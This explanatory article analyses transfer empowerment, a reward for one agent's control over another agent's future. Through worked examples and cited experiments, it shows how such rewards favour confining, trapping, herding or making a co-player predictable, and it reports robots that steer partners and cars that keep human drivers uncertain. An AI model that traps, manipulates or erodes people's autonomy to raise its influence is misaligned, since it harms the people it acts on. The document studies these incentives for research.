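# Rewarding an agent for control over another agent's future: why trapping, herding and dependence can pay

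## What does it mean to reward an agent for control over another agent's future?

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by scoring its actions and adjusting its behaviour to increase the total of these scores, called rewards. Designers usually tie rewards to a task, such as winning a game or delivering a parcel. An agent can also compute an intrinsic reward, which is independent of any task, from its own interaction with its surroundings. Researchers have based intrinsic rewards on novelty, learning progress, prediction error and control. Empowerment, a measure of control from information theory, quantifies how much an agent could change what it will later perceive. Transfer empowerment extends this to two agents, measuring how much one could change what the other will later perceive. A designer can use this measure as the influencing agent's reward.

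In a three-by-three grid, one agent, the co-player, stands in the middle cell. The other, the rewarded agent, stands beside the grid at a panel with four buttons, each of which starts a conveyor belt that carries the co-player to a different corner. From the panel, the rewarded agent can send the co-player to any of the four corners, but it loses that ability if it walks away. A reward for control over the co-player's future is therefore higher at the panel than away from it, and the agent gets this reward whether or not it presses a button.

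### Measuring control in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is before anyone looks at it. If the co-player is equally likely to end up in any of the four corners, an observer needs the answers to two yes-or-no questions to locate it (north or south? east or west?), and the entropy is 2 bits. Two equally likely corners give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. For a quantity $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the formula is

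$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Entropy is lower when the odds are uneven. If a co-player ends up in one corner 90% of the time and in another 10% of the time, the entropy of its final position is only 0.47 bits.

Mutual information measures how many bits knowing one variable removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another: $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. By itself it is a poor measure of control, because it is symmetric. If the rewarded agent only follows the co-player around, their positions have high mutual information even though the agent has no control over where the co-player goes.

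Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), dealt with this by borrowing from the theory of communication. They treated an agent's actions as a signal that it sends, its later sensor reading as the signal that arrives, and the world in between as the channel. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve:

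$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

The maximisation assumes that the agent chooses its actions freely, with nothing else in the world prompting them. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*, their review of the field, that this makes capacity a causal quantity, which measures the influence of actions on outcomes, so an agent gets no credit for merely following another.

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's own actions to its own future sensor state. With $A^n$ for a sequence of $n$ actions, $S_{t+n}$ for the sensor state $n$ steps later and $r$ for the current state of the world, it is

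$$\mathfrak{E}_n(r) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid r).$$

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as an all-purpose guide for an organism or robot with no particular goal, in the spirit of "everything else being equal, keep your options open". When the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about. On an open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stand still can reach 5 cells in one step and 61 in five, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits over one step and 5.93 bits over five.

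The result depends on what the agent can sense. When Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on the grid, the five-step figure rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent could also choose where the box ended up. For an agent that could not perceive the box, the figure stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere, because the measure counts only influence that reaches the receiving sensor.

Empowerment depends just as much on the horizon $n$, the number of steps ahead at which influence is measured. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) points out that the calculation includes only what the actions can reach within the horizon. An object that the agent can manipulate increases empowerment sharply once the horizon is long enough to include it, but a control panel five steps away adds nothing to a three-step score. Most work also assumes that the agent fixes its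 whole action sequence in advance. If the agent can instead observe and adjust as it goes, its empowerment can only stay the same or rise, which matters when it is trying to influence something that makes its own decisions.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Transfer empowerment keeps the formula and changes the receiver. Write $A$ for the actions of the rewarded agent, over whatever horizon applies, and $S_B$ for the co-player's sensor state at the end of it. Then

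$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S_B),$$

computed, like empowerment, from a given current state. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, set this kind of channel beside the ordinary ones for a robot and a human who share a room. With two agents there are four channels to keep apart.

| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose future sensor state | What an agent that maximises it tends to do |
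|---|---|---|---|
| Own empowerment | Rewarded agent | Rewarded agent | Keep itself able to act |
| Co-player's empowerment | Co-player | Co-player | Widen what the co-player can do for itself |
| Transfer empowerment | Rewarded agent | Co-player | Stay where its own actions can affect the co-player |
| Reverse transfer empowerment | Co-player | Rewarded agent | Stay where the co-player can affect it, and react reliably |

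Raising the co-player's empowerment is different from raising transfer empowerment. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam bars the human's way but does not harm the robot. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets the human pass. A robot that maximises its transfer empowerment to the human would instead score by being able to block and unblock the beam at will, provided that this changes where the human ends up. It has no such reason to clear the path.

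The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, uses "transfer empowerment" for increasing the control that *other* agents have and "assistance empowerment" for an agent's influence on others, which is close to the reverse of the usage here. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) keeps the name "transfer empowerment" but ends the channel at the other agent's next action instead of its sensor, to isolate influence on decisions. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, use "altruistic" for agents that maximise another agent's empowerment, and leave influence over others to future work.

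Salge and Polani prefer the channel from human to robot because control over a shared variable is limited, so if one agent has all of it, the other has none. A robot rewarded for its influence on the human would have an incentive to take control away from the human. They therefore advise against rewarding an agent for transfer empowerment from itself to its co-player. In their simulation, the robot shuts down when the human comes close, so the human can control whether it shuts down by approaching or keeping away. The robot's own empowerment starts to fall in the same ring around the human where the human gains this control.

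A related result looks at the matter from the receiving end. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent's plasticity as how far its observations can influence its actions. When two poker players, Alice and Bob, observe only each other's actions, Alice's empowerment is the same number as Bob's plasticity. Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's empowerment and its plasticity, taken over the same stretch of time, cannot together exceed a fixed ceiling. In the extreme case, a Bob whom Alice can influence to the full has no influence left over what he himself observes. (Their channel ends at Bob's actions and not at his sensors, so the theorem does not carry over to transfer empowerment as it stands, but the tension is the same one.)

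### Potential influence

Capacity measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it goes on to do. To score a state, the calculation considers every way of choosing actions from there and keeps the one that conveys the most bits. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe this maximisation as a way to score the state, not as a claim about how anyone will behave. The agent's actual behaviour comes from a separate choice, in which it heads for a high-scoring state among those it can reach.

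Salge and Polani use a cliff to illustrate the difference between potential and realised influence. An empowerment-maximising agent may prefer a spot from which it could jump, because jumping adds one more distinguishable future. It need not jump, since the bottom may be a poor place to be, and if its footing is uncertain, it stands a little further back. Similarly, the agent with the button panel collects its 2 bits just by standing at the panel. If it were rewarded for realised influence, the effect of the action it actually takes, it would have to press a button.

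Large-scale versions of the method keep the two choices separate. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, train one policy to determine how many different skills the agent can execute from a given state, and another to move to states where that number is high. In Crafter, a survival game, the resulting agent builds itself a house at night, when enemies appear. The agent maximises its own empowerment, measured over its inventory, so the result shows that such a reward can now drive complex behaviour, but not what behaviour transfer empowerment would drive.

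Capacity is hard to compute, so researchers often substitute the mutual information that the agent's *current* behaviour produces, which can never exceed the capacity. *Scaling Empowered Agents* calls this effective empowerment, and *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a version of it to estimate how much language-model agents steer their environments. The substitute changes the incentives slightly, because an agent that always presses the same button conveys zero bits. An agent rewarded this way earns reward only if it keeps varying what it does to the co-player.

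Neither version accounts for what is good for the co-player. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that empowerment does not include goals at all, and they construct cases in which a maximiser chooses to give a human broad influence over things irrelevant to any goal the human might have. The same problem arises between agents. If one corner of the grid holds food and the other three hold traps, the panel is still worth 2 bits.

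### Two ways to score

Applied to the two agents, the formula for mutual information reads

$$I(A;S_B) = H(S_B) - H(S_B \mid A).$$

$H(S_B)$ measures the variety of states in which the co-player may end up. $H(S_B \mid A)$ measures the variety that remains once the rewarded agent's action is known. A high score requires many possible futures for the co-player and little doubt about which one follows each action.

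The remainder has two sources, chance and the co-player's own choices. With $B$ for the co-player's actions, it splits exactly:

$$H(S_B \mid A) = I(B; S_B \mid A) + H(S_B \mid A, B).$$

$H(S_B \mid A, B)$ is the uncertainty that remains when both agents' actions are known, which is pure chance. $I(B; S_B \mid A)$ is the co-player's influence over its own future. In a world without chance, the amount subtracted from the rewarded agent's score therefore equals that influence. Shah and colleagues model the reverse case, in which each agent sends a signal to its own future state and the other agents' actions arrive as interference. If the signal is instead one agent's influence on another, the other agent's control over itself becomes the noise.

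Only the influence that the co-player actually exercises counts here. A co-player that could go anywhere but always does the same thing adds nothing to the remainder. Belikov notes something similar about an agent's own empowerment, which other agents normally disturb but which stays high when they are highly regular or submissive. The rewarded agent has to predict what the co-player will do to compute any of this, and the score depends on that prediction. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) gave a game adversary a mixed reward that included transfer empowerment, and assumed that the player picks actions at random.

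The values below are calculated from the definitions for the conveyor belt example. Each row uses the mix of button presses that achieves capacity, and when the co-player chooses among corners, it picks each with equal probability.

| Situation | Variety $H(S_B)$ | Remainder $H(S_B \mid A)$ | Transfer empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four buttons leads to its own corner | 2 | 0 | 2 |
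| Two buttons lead to one corner, two to another | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same two corners, but one time in ten the co-player gets off and goes to the other one | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| The buttons decide between east and west, the co-player between north and south | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The co-player walks to any corner it likes and the buttons do nothing | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With four actions and four distinct results, the rewarded agent has 2 bits. If rewiring the panel leaves only two possible results, the agent has 1 bit, although it still has four buttons. It also has 1 bit in the row where the co-player chooses between north and south. There the co-player has twice as many places to be and a real choice among them, but the rewarded agent gains nothing because the remainder grows by as much as the variety. Walling off the two northern corners would not help the rewarded agent either, since variety and remainder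 would both drop by 1 bit. Giving the co-player options increases the reward only if the rewarded agent's action still selects among the outcomes, and removing options increases it only if they were weakening the link between action and outcome.

With the two-corner panel and a co-player that strays one time in ten, the rewarded agent scores 0.53 bits. It can raise this score by opening the other two corners and giving each a button. If the co-player still strays one time in ten, now to any of the other three corners with equal chance, the score becomes 1.37 bits. The agent could instead leave the corners shut and fit a rail that keeps the co-player on the belt, but that gives only 1 bit. The rail is better when the co-player strays four times in ten. The original panel then scores 0.03 bits, opening the corners raises the score to 0.40, and the rail still raises it to 1.

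Opening corners is a limited kind of help, since someone else picks the corner, but it does enlarge the set of places the co-player can reach. Help tends to increase the variety of the co-player's possible futures, while restraint tends to reduce the uncertainty that remains once the agent's actions are known. Transfer empowerment rewards both and favours neither. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, by Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, included it in the reward of a helpful companion, and the 2018 adversary's reward included it with the same positive sign. The rest of the companion's reward favoured the player's own empowerment, while the rest of the adversary's penalised it. When transfer empowerment is the only reward, the environment and the co-player's habits determine whether restraint earns more reward than help.

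## Why does confining a co-player raise the reward?

A co-player's own choices act as noise on the rewarded agent's channel, so the agent can raise its transfer empowerment by taking some of those choices away. The gain depends on what the agent can still do to the co-player afterwards and on how well it could predict the co-player beforehand.

### A ring of eight cells

An invented example makes the trade exact. It is only an illustration and does not come from any experiment. Eight cells, numbered 0 to 7, form a ring, and the co-player stands in one of them. In each step the rewarded agent chooses a push $A$ of 0 to 7 cells clockwise. At the same moment the co-player makes a move $B$ of its own, which it picks at random, with equal odds, from $k$ different options. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. From a starting cell $s$, the co-player ends up in cell

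$$S_B = (s + A + B) \bmod 8,$$

where "mod 8" means that the count starts again at 0 after cell 7.

Suppose the agent uses all eight pushes equally often. The co-player is then equally likely to end up in any of the eight cells, whatever it does itself, so the variety $H(S_B)$ is 3 bits. For an observer who knows the push, $k$ equally likely cells remain, one for each move the co-player might have made, so the remainder $H(S_B \mid A)$ is $\log_2 k$. No other mix of pushes does better, because the remainder is the same for every mix and eight cells cannot hold more than 3 bits of variety. The capacity is therefore

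$$C = 3 - \log_2 k.$$

| Moves the co-player chooses from ($k$) | Variety | Remainder | Transfer empowerment | Co-player's own empowerment while the agent stays idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If the agent does nothing, the co-player can reach $k$ cells by itself, so its empowerment is $\log_2 k$. Each time the agent halves the number of cells the co-player can reach by itself, the co-player loses one bit and the agent gains one. The variety of positions the co-player can end up in stays the same, because the agent can still push it anywhere on the ring.

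Information theorists call this arrangement a modulo-additive channel. *On the Multiple Access Channel with Asymmetric Noisy State Information* (2012) gives the limits for two senders who share one. With $q$ possible outcomes and random noise $Z$, the two senders together can get at most $\log_2 q - H(Z)$ bits through. On the ring, that leaves 3 bits for the agent and the co-player to divide. If a slippery floor added one bit of noise, they would have 2.

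Salge and Polani argue that control over a shared variable is a limited resource, and on the ring this holds exactly when control is measured in bits. *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, by Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, describes the environment as a "choke point" that all agents' actions must pass through before they reach any agent's sensors. One of the paper's examples is in effect a ring of two cells. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the result is 0 if the choices match and 1 if they differ, so the agents have only one bit to share.

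However, confining a co-player raises the reward only when the co-player's choices disturb the same thing that the agent's actions affect. Capdepuy and colleagues also placed two agents on a row of tiles, where each could step left, step right or stay, and calculated how many bits the pair could convey in one step without coordinating. When the agents were two tiles apart, the total was about 3.17 bits, the full $\log_2 3$ for each. When they were next to each other and could get in each other's way, it dropped to 2.5. At a distance, each agent controlled its own position and they had nothing to compete for. The same was true on the conveyor belt when the agent chose between east and west and the co-player between north and south.

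Unpredictability also builds up over a longer horizon. Suppose the co-player tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to stay put or move one cell clockwise, and the agent fixes all its pushes in advance. The agent's transfer empowerment is then 2 bits over one step, 1.5 over two, 1.19 over three and 0.97 over four. Stopping the coin tosses would raise it to 3 bits in every case, so the gain from confinement grows from 1 bit over one step to about 2 over four. An agent that can watch and adjust its pushes corrects for every toss except the last, so its score stays at 2 bits however long the horizon is.

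### A cage needs a lever

Taking away the co-player's choices raises the reward only if the agent can still affect where the co-player goes. If the agent bolts the co-player to cell 3, the co-player can't move, but the agent's pushes can't move it either. The variety is then zero, and so is the transfer empowerment, just as when the co-player is out of reach. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) gives the general rule that capacity is zero when every action leads to the same next state.

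Between the bolt and the open ring lie cages of different sizes. Suppose that a cage of $m$ cells puts an end to the co-player's own movement, but that the agent can still place the co-player in any of the $m$ cells. The agent then has $\log_2 m$ bits, compared with $3 - \log_2 k$ on the open ring, so the cage pays when $m \times k$ is greater than 8. If the co-player picks from all eight moves, a cage of two cells is already an improvement. If it picks from two, the cage must have at least five cells, and if it always makes the same move, no cage is worth building. (A cage whose door the agent can open and shut is a different matter, because the door is itself a lever.)

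An agent can push a co-player by force, without its cooperation. But if the agent's only influence is through the co-player's reactions, confinement can remove that influence along with the noise. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent has zero empowerment exactly when whatever it faces has zero plasticity, meaning that nothing the agent does affects the other side's behaviour.

Transfer empowerment requires that the agent can still influence the co-player, but a related reward does favour plain immobility. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for making the world predictable. In their main method, the agent keeps a running estimate of the state of the world, including the parts it cannot currently see, and earns more when that estimate settles into a few familiar states. Their example is an agent that builds a fence around a goat to keep track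 of it.

In one of Rhinehart and colleagues' test worlds, particles drift in one of two rooms, and the agent can stop a particle permanently by tagging it. Agents rewarded only for predictable camera images often hid in the empty room, while agents using the main method sought out the particles and froze them. In a three-dimensional room with a bouncing box, agents using the main method tended to freeze the box, while another variant trapped it against the wall. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several such robots in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other. They also warn that such an agent might trap or destroy living things unless it estimated that cooperation would leave it with less uncertainty.

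A frozen particle is ideal for an agent rewarded for predictability, but it provides no transfer empowerment, since no later action can change where it is. A particle still drifting within reach provides some, because the agent can decide whether it stops or travels on. By the definition, then, an agent rewarded for transfer empowerment would do better to stay close without using the tag. Rhinehart and colleagues also trained agents on an estimate of their own empowerment, and these agents did not learn to control the moving objects at all. No agent in the comparison was rewarded for transfer empowerment, so the trapping in these experiments is evidence about rewards for predictability. It shows how readily a trained agent can discover confinement when confinement raises its reward.

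### Prediction as a substitute for restraint

On the ring, the agent loses bits because it does not know what the co-player is about to do. If it knew, the movement itself would be harmless. Suppose the co-player stands in cell 0 and the agent learns, before it pushes, that the co-player will move 2 cells. To put it in cell 5, the agent pushes by 3. It can do the same for any other target, so it has all 3 bits even though the co-player picks from eight moves and nobody has restrained it. (The signal that the agent sends is now the target cell, and the push follows from the target and the forecast.)

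*A Study on Arbitrarily Varying Channels with Causal Side Information* (2017) gives Erez and Zamir's formula for the capacity of such a channel when the sender has advance information. The capacity is the logarithm of the number of outcomes minus the entropy of the error that remains after the best possible prediction, so even partial knowledge raises the agent's score. If the agent learns only whether the move will be one of 0 to 3 or one of 4 to 7, its score rises from 0 bits to 1, the same as if it had halved the co-player's moves. If it forecasts the exact move correctly nine times out of ten, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other seven moves, it scores 2.25 bits. That is more than it would score without a forecast by restricting the co-player to two moves.

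Control theory has a general version of this exchange. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd prove that each bit a controller learns about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without that information. In their simplest example, a system is in state 0 or state 1, and the controller can either leave the state alone or flip it. The controller cannot make the state any more certain without observing it. If it does observe the state, it can flip it when necessary and always get the state it wants. Touchette and Lloyd add that the controller would not need this information if it had an action that drove both states into one. Information and actions of this kind can therefore substitute for each other, so an agent that lacks one has a reason to acquire the other.

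Foresight leaves the co-player better off than a cage does, but it is not harmless. Capdepuy and colleagues show that information about each other's actions lets agents claim larger individual shares of the channel without increasing the total. An agent that uses its foresight to the full can make the co-player end up where the agent wants it, whatever move the co-player makes. But the agent does not have to do this to earn the reward. Transfer empowerment measures potential influence, so an agent that can foresee the move gets its 3 bits even if it cancels nothing, in which case the co-player keeps the use of all eight moves. In a cage, the co-player loses those moves whether or not the agent ever pushes.

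An agent also cannot always predict what its co-player will do. Capdepuy and colleagues point out that an agent cannot know what another is doing at the same moment unless that action depends on something both can access, such as a routine or a signal. If the co-player chooses by tossing a coin in private, the agent cannot predict the choice and can remove the resulting noise only by restraining the co-player.

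### When the agent's model is wrong

The agent calculates its reward from a model of the co-player. Salge and Polani note that uncertainty lowers empowerment by the same amount whether it comes from real noise or from errors in the model. The agent is therefore biased towards confinement whenever it mistakes purposeful behaviour for random behaviour.

Suppose the co-player on the ring wants to get home to cell 0. Nine times out of ten it makes the move that would take it there, and otherwise it picks one of the other seven at random, with equal odds. An agent that knows this already has 2.25 bits and would gain 0.75 by restricting the co-player to a single move. An agent whose model treats all eight moves as equally likely believes it has 0 bits and expects to gain 3, four times the true figure. If the co-player heads for home every time, the true gain is zero, but the second agent still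 expects to gain 3.

Researchers do use models of this kind, as in Guckelsberger and colleagues' game adversary. Salge and Polani illustrate how much the assumption matters with a game companion whose reward included its own empowerment. When its model treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, it kept out of the player's way. It became less inclined to flee once the model excluded the possibility that the player would kill it.

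Confinement also hides the mistake, because when the co-player has only one move left, the good and bad models make the same prediction and the agent's estimate of 3 bits is correct. An agent that restrains the co-player early therefore misses the observations from which it would have learned that most of the restraint was unnecessary.

### Why the agent cannot walk away

An agent that seeks only its own empowerment has a gentler way to deal with an unpredictable neighbour. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, Salge, Glackin and Polani simulated two round agents on a flat plane, with the second heading towards the area where the first one started. The first agent could turn by up to 45 degrees in each step. To find its empowerment over four steps, they ran all 625 four-step sequences of five steering settings ten times each and measured how closely its final position and speed depended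 on the steering. The second agent steered at random in one scenario, went straight ahead as the first agent's model predicted in another, and was an immovable obstacle in a third.

Empowerment dropped most where the first agent might or might not collide with the random one. It dropped much less near the predictable agent and the immovable one. Salge and colleagues then let the first agent steer towards the next state with the highest empowerment, and it avoided noise rather than contact in general. From a range of starting points, only three of its paths ended in a collision with the random agent, while most ran into the predictable one.

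Keeping away works for this agent because its sensor moves with it. Under transfer empowerment, the receiving end of the channel is in the co-player, so moving away weakens the agent's signal without reducing the noise from the co-player's unpredictability. On the ring, walking away amounts to giving up the push, which yields 0 bits.

If the first agent on the plane had been rewarded for transfer empowerment instead, the positions where no collision was possible and its own empowerment was undisturbed would have scored zero, because from there it could not affect the other agent within the four steps. With the immovable agent, every position would have scored zero. Salge and colleagues did not run this version, but this follows from the definition. The agent would have to seek contact, and to raise its score further it would have to predict the co-player, restrain it, or use the co-player's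 reactions to steer it.

Designers may want this attachment. Salge and Polani expect a robot driven only by its own empowerment to drift away from its human over time, and one motive for developing transfer empowerment was to keep it close. But this incentive also takes away the easiest way to cope with someone unpredictable, which is to keep a distance. The remaining peaceful option is to learn how the other behaves. Salge and colleagues suggest that an agent might do better in the long run by interacting with an unpredictable neighbour, because it could build a better model and lose less to noise in later encounters. This requires a horizon long enough to include those encounters and a neighbour whose behaviour has a pattern to learn.

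Shah and colleagues tested two agents that could not move apart. They joined the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each pendulum could apply a turning force at its own hinge and was rewarded only for its own empowerment, measured over its own angle. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one in check through the tendon. Pendulums of similar strength could both get upright, but each then generally had less empowerment than when one dominated. So the stronger pendulum confined the weaker one without being rewarded for influencing it. The weaker one's movements disturbed the stronger one's control over its own angle, and the stronger one could not move out of range. If the stronger pendulum were rewarded for control over the weaker one's angle, holding the weaker one down would raise the reward only while the stronger one could still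 use the tendon to move it.

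## How can an agent steer a co-player that is free to move?

The two pendulums pulled on each other through a tendon, and on the ring the agent moved the co-player by force. An agent can also move a co-player without touching it, as long as the co-player notices what the agent does and reacts. A sheepdog moves a flock across an open field this way.

Salge and Polani separate two causal paths from one agent's actions to another agent's sensors. On the direct path, the first agent changes the environment and the other perceives the result, as when the conveyor belt carries the co-player to a corner. On the reaction path, the first agent does something that the other perceives, and the other then changes its own situation by responding. Herding uses the reaction path. (A reward for influence on a co-player's actions, like the one in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep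 Reinforcement Learning* (2018), covers only the part of this path that ends at the response.)

Salge and Polani illustrated the reaction path by simulating a robot that copies a human's movements whenever it can see the human. Transfer empowerment from the human to the robot was high wherever the robot had a clear view of the human, except where it was so close that a safety switch turned it off. The robot does not have to copy the human's movements, as long as it responds to them consistently. A human could learn these responses and use them as a simple language of gestures.

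By the same reasoning, a rewarded agent that does the steering has an incentive to stay where the co-player can see it, though not necessarily to come close. Salge and Polani advise against rewarding a robot for control over a human, partly because a robot can adjust its own reactions but not a human's. Later experiments suggest that robots can change other agents' reactions too.

### What a reliable reaction is worth

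Suppose a co-player stands in an open field and the rewarded agent can drive it north, east, south or west. The co-player goes where the agent drives it with probability $r$, and otherwise picks one of the other three directions at random. If the agent uses all four directions equally often, which is the best mix here, the variety is 2 bits. The remainder is the uncertainty about whether the co-player went where it was driven and, if not, which way it went instead. Subtracting this gives

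$$C = 2 + r\log_2 r + (1-r)\log_2\frac{1-r}{3}.$$

| Reliability $r$ | Remainder | Transfer empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 1.37 |
| 0.7 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

At $r = 0.25$ the agent has no influence, because the co-player's direction is unrelated to what the agent does. At $r = 0$ it has some, because it can rule out one direction by driving the co-player that way. If the co-player always went in exactly the opposite direction, the agent would have the full 2 bits of influence, since it could send the co-player any way it chose by driving it the opposite way.

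The gains are largest when $r$ is close to 1. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.63 bits, almost as much as raising it from 0.25 to 0.7. An agent whose co-player mostly complies therefore still has a strong incentive to make it comply every time.

Walls can even lower the agent's score. Suppose $r$ is 0.7 and the agent fences off two of the four directions. If the co-player divides its choices between the other two in the same proportions as before, it now goes where it is driven seven times out of eight. But the agent has only two outcomes to choose between, so its score falls from 0.64 bits to 0.46. In this example, the fence raises the score only if $r$ is below about 0.43 (except at exactly 0.25, where both scores are zero).

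On the ring, a co-player that always made the same move was ideal, because the agent could push it anywhere. In the open field, a co-player that always walks north is just as predictable but gives the agent 0 bits of control, because the agent cannot push it and it ignores what the agent does. Herding requires a co-player that responds predictably to each of the agent's actions, and differently to different actions.

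### Fear, trust and habit

Transfer empowerment depends on how reliably the co-player reacts to the agent, whatever the reason. One co-player might run away from the agent out of fear. Another might follow the agent's directions because they have led to food before, and a third might turn towards whichever lamp the agent lights, out of habit. If each reacts this way nine times out of ten, transfer empowerment is 1.37 bits in all three cases, so it does not distinguish a threat from a useful signal.

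*Re-Solving the Shepherding Problem* (2026) simulates a single "transporter" that has to bring a group to a target on an unbounded plane. Some members move away from the transporter out of fear when it comes near, and others are attracted and move towards it. The transporter does not know which are which, but it can observe whether the nearest one is approaching or retreating. It heads straight for the target as long as any member follows, and goes back to driving the group from behind when none do.

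An agent can also deliberately make a co-player's reaction more reliable. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes an autonomous car that has to slow down a human driver near roadworks. If the car brakes for no apparent reason, the driver learns to overtake it. The car does better by first earning the driver's trust, so that the driver follows it, and then slowing down gradually. The aim here is safety, but a car could use the same trust to slow the driver for any other purpose.

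### Robots that learned to steer

Xie and colleagues trained robots to deal with a partner that changes its strategy between encounters. The robot learned to use each encounter to predict the partner's next strategy, and it chose its actions to maximise its task reward over many encounters. It received no bonus for influencing the partner, and the method did not use transfer empowerment.

In one simulation, the robot had to get close to a hidden target on a circle. After each encounter, the target moved one step clockwise if the robot finished inside the circle and one step anticlockwise if it finished outside. A version of the robot that considered only the current encounter chased the target around. The full version stopped short or overshot to keep the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point. Xie and colleagues describe the target as trapped, although there was no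 wall and the robot never touched it.

The robot's choice to finish inside or outside determines which of two positions the target moves to next, so its transfer empowerment is 1 bit. Over three encounters, it can choose among four positions, which is 2 bits. These values are the same wherever the target is on the circle, so an agent rewarded only for transfer empowerment would have had no reason to keep the target in one place. The trapping came from the task reward, which was higher when the target was near the start.

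In the second experiment, two robot arms played air hockey. The striker always aimed away from the spot where the blocker had last blocked a shot. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of the shots, and one trained with a standard reinforcement learning method stopped 44% of the last 100. The blocker that modelled the striker's strategy stopped 91%. It also received a bonus for blocks on the left, and it got the striker to aim left 41% of the time, compared with about a third when the blocker ignored its influence on later shots. The blocker steered the striker without trapping it, since the striker still changed its aim after every shot. The influencing version was too brittle to play against people, because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle and failed when their shots were less precise.

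Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, added an explicit reward for keeping the partner's strategy from changing. With $\beta$ as the weight of this stability reward, the total was

$$R = (1-\beta)\,R_{\text{task}} + \beta\,R_{\text{stable}},$$

where $R_{\text{stable}}$ falls as the partner's estimated strategy moves further from the previous one. They set $\beta$ to 0.5 and tested the method in seven simulated tasks. In a driving task, a slow car tried to cut off the robot's car unless the robot had passed early on the left, in which case the slow car kept to the right the next time. The robot learned this convention, and its method was the only one in the comparison that avoided all collisions. In another task, a speaker tended to change the meaning of its messages unless the listening robot passed close by. The robot learned to make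 this detour, although it led away from the goal.

Wang and colleagues varied the weight on the stability reward in a version of the circle task and found that values between about 0.4 and 0.8 worked best. At lower weights the robot did not learn to stabilise its partner, and at higher weights it neglected the task. The stability reward also differs from transfer empowerment, because it is highest for a partner that does the same thing whatever the robot does, while transfer empowerment on the reaction path is 0 bits for such a partner.

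The partners in both sets of experiments followed fixed rules, apart from a small air hockey trial with one human. The experiments show that a learning agent can discover which of its actions change a partner's strategy, but partners that follow fixed rules, unlike people, cannot notice the steering and stop cooperating.

### When people stop reacting

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, measured how quickly this happens. Their autonomous car earned reward for slowing a human driver without a collision, and it planned as if drivers always respond the same way. Each of 45 online participants and 10 people in a driving simulator met the car 36 times. It slowed people down at first, but by the end the online participants chose to pass it more often and the simulator drivers got further along the road. In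 the terms of the open field, $r$ had fallen, so an agent that estimates its transfer empowerment from the first few encounters would overestimate how much it has later.

Sagheb and colleagues then built robots that accounted for this adaptation and kept their influence by being hard to predict. One was a drone that repeatedly crossed paths with 11 people. It received a bonus, on top of its task reward, for leaving people uncertain about what it was trying to do, and it switched at random between giving way early and giving way only at close range. Over 25 crossings per person, it spent less time backing away than a drone that always gave way at the same distance.

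In a further test with 20 drivers, a car that planned for how they would adapt over the long term slowed them more than either the standard car or a standard car with random noise added to its controls. Jittery driving alone was therefore not enough to produce the same slowdown. The drivers rated this car the hardest to predict and said they changed their driving most in response to it.

This approach reduces the co-player's trust in the agent. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, had 30 people drive against a merging car in three modes, with 20 merges in each. The trust mode made the car accommodating and easy to read, the influence mode kept drivers unsure whether it would yield, and the adaptive mode switched between the two. Drivers exploited the trust mode and yielded less and less. The adaptive mode was about as effective as the influence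 mode at getting them to yield. On a seven-point scale, median trust was 5 in the trust mode, 3 in the adaptive mode and 2 in the influence mode.

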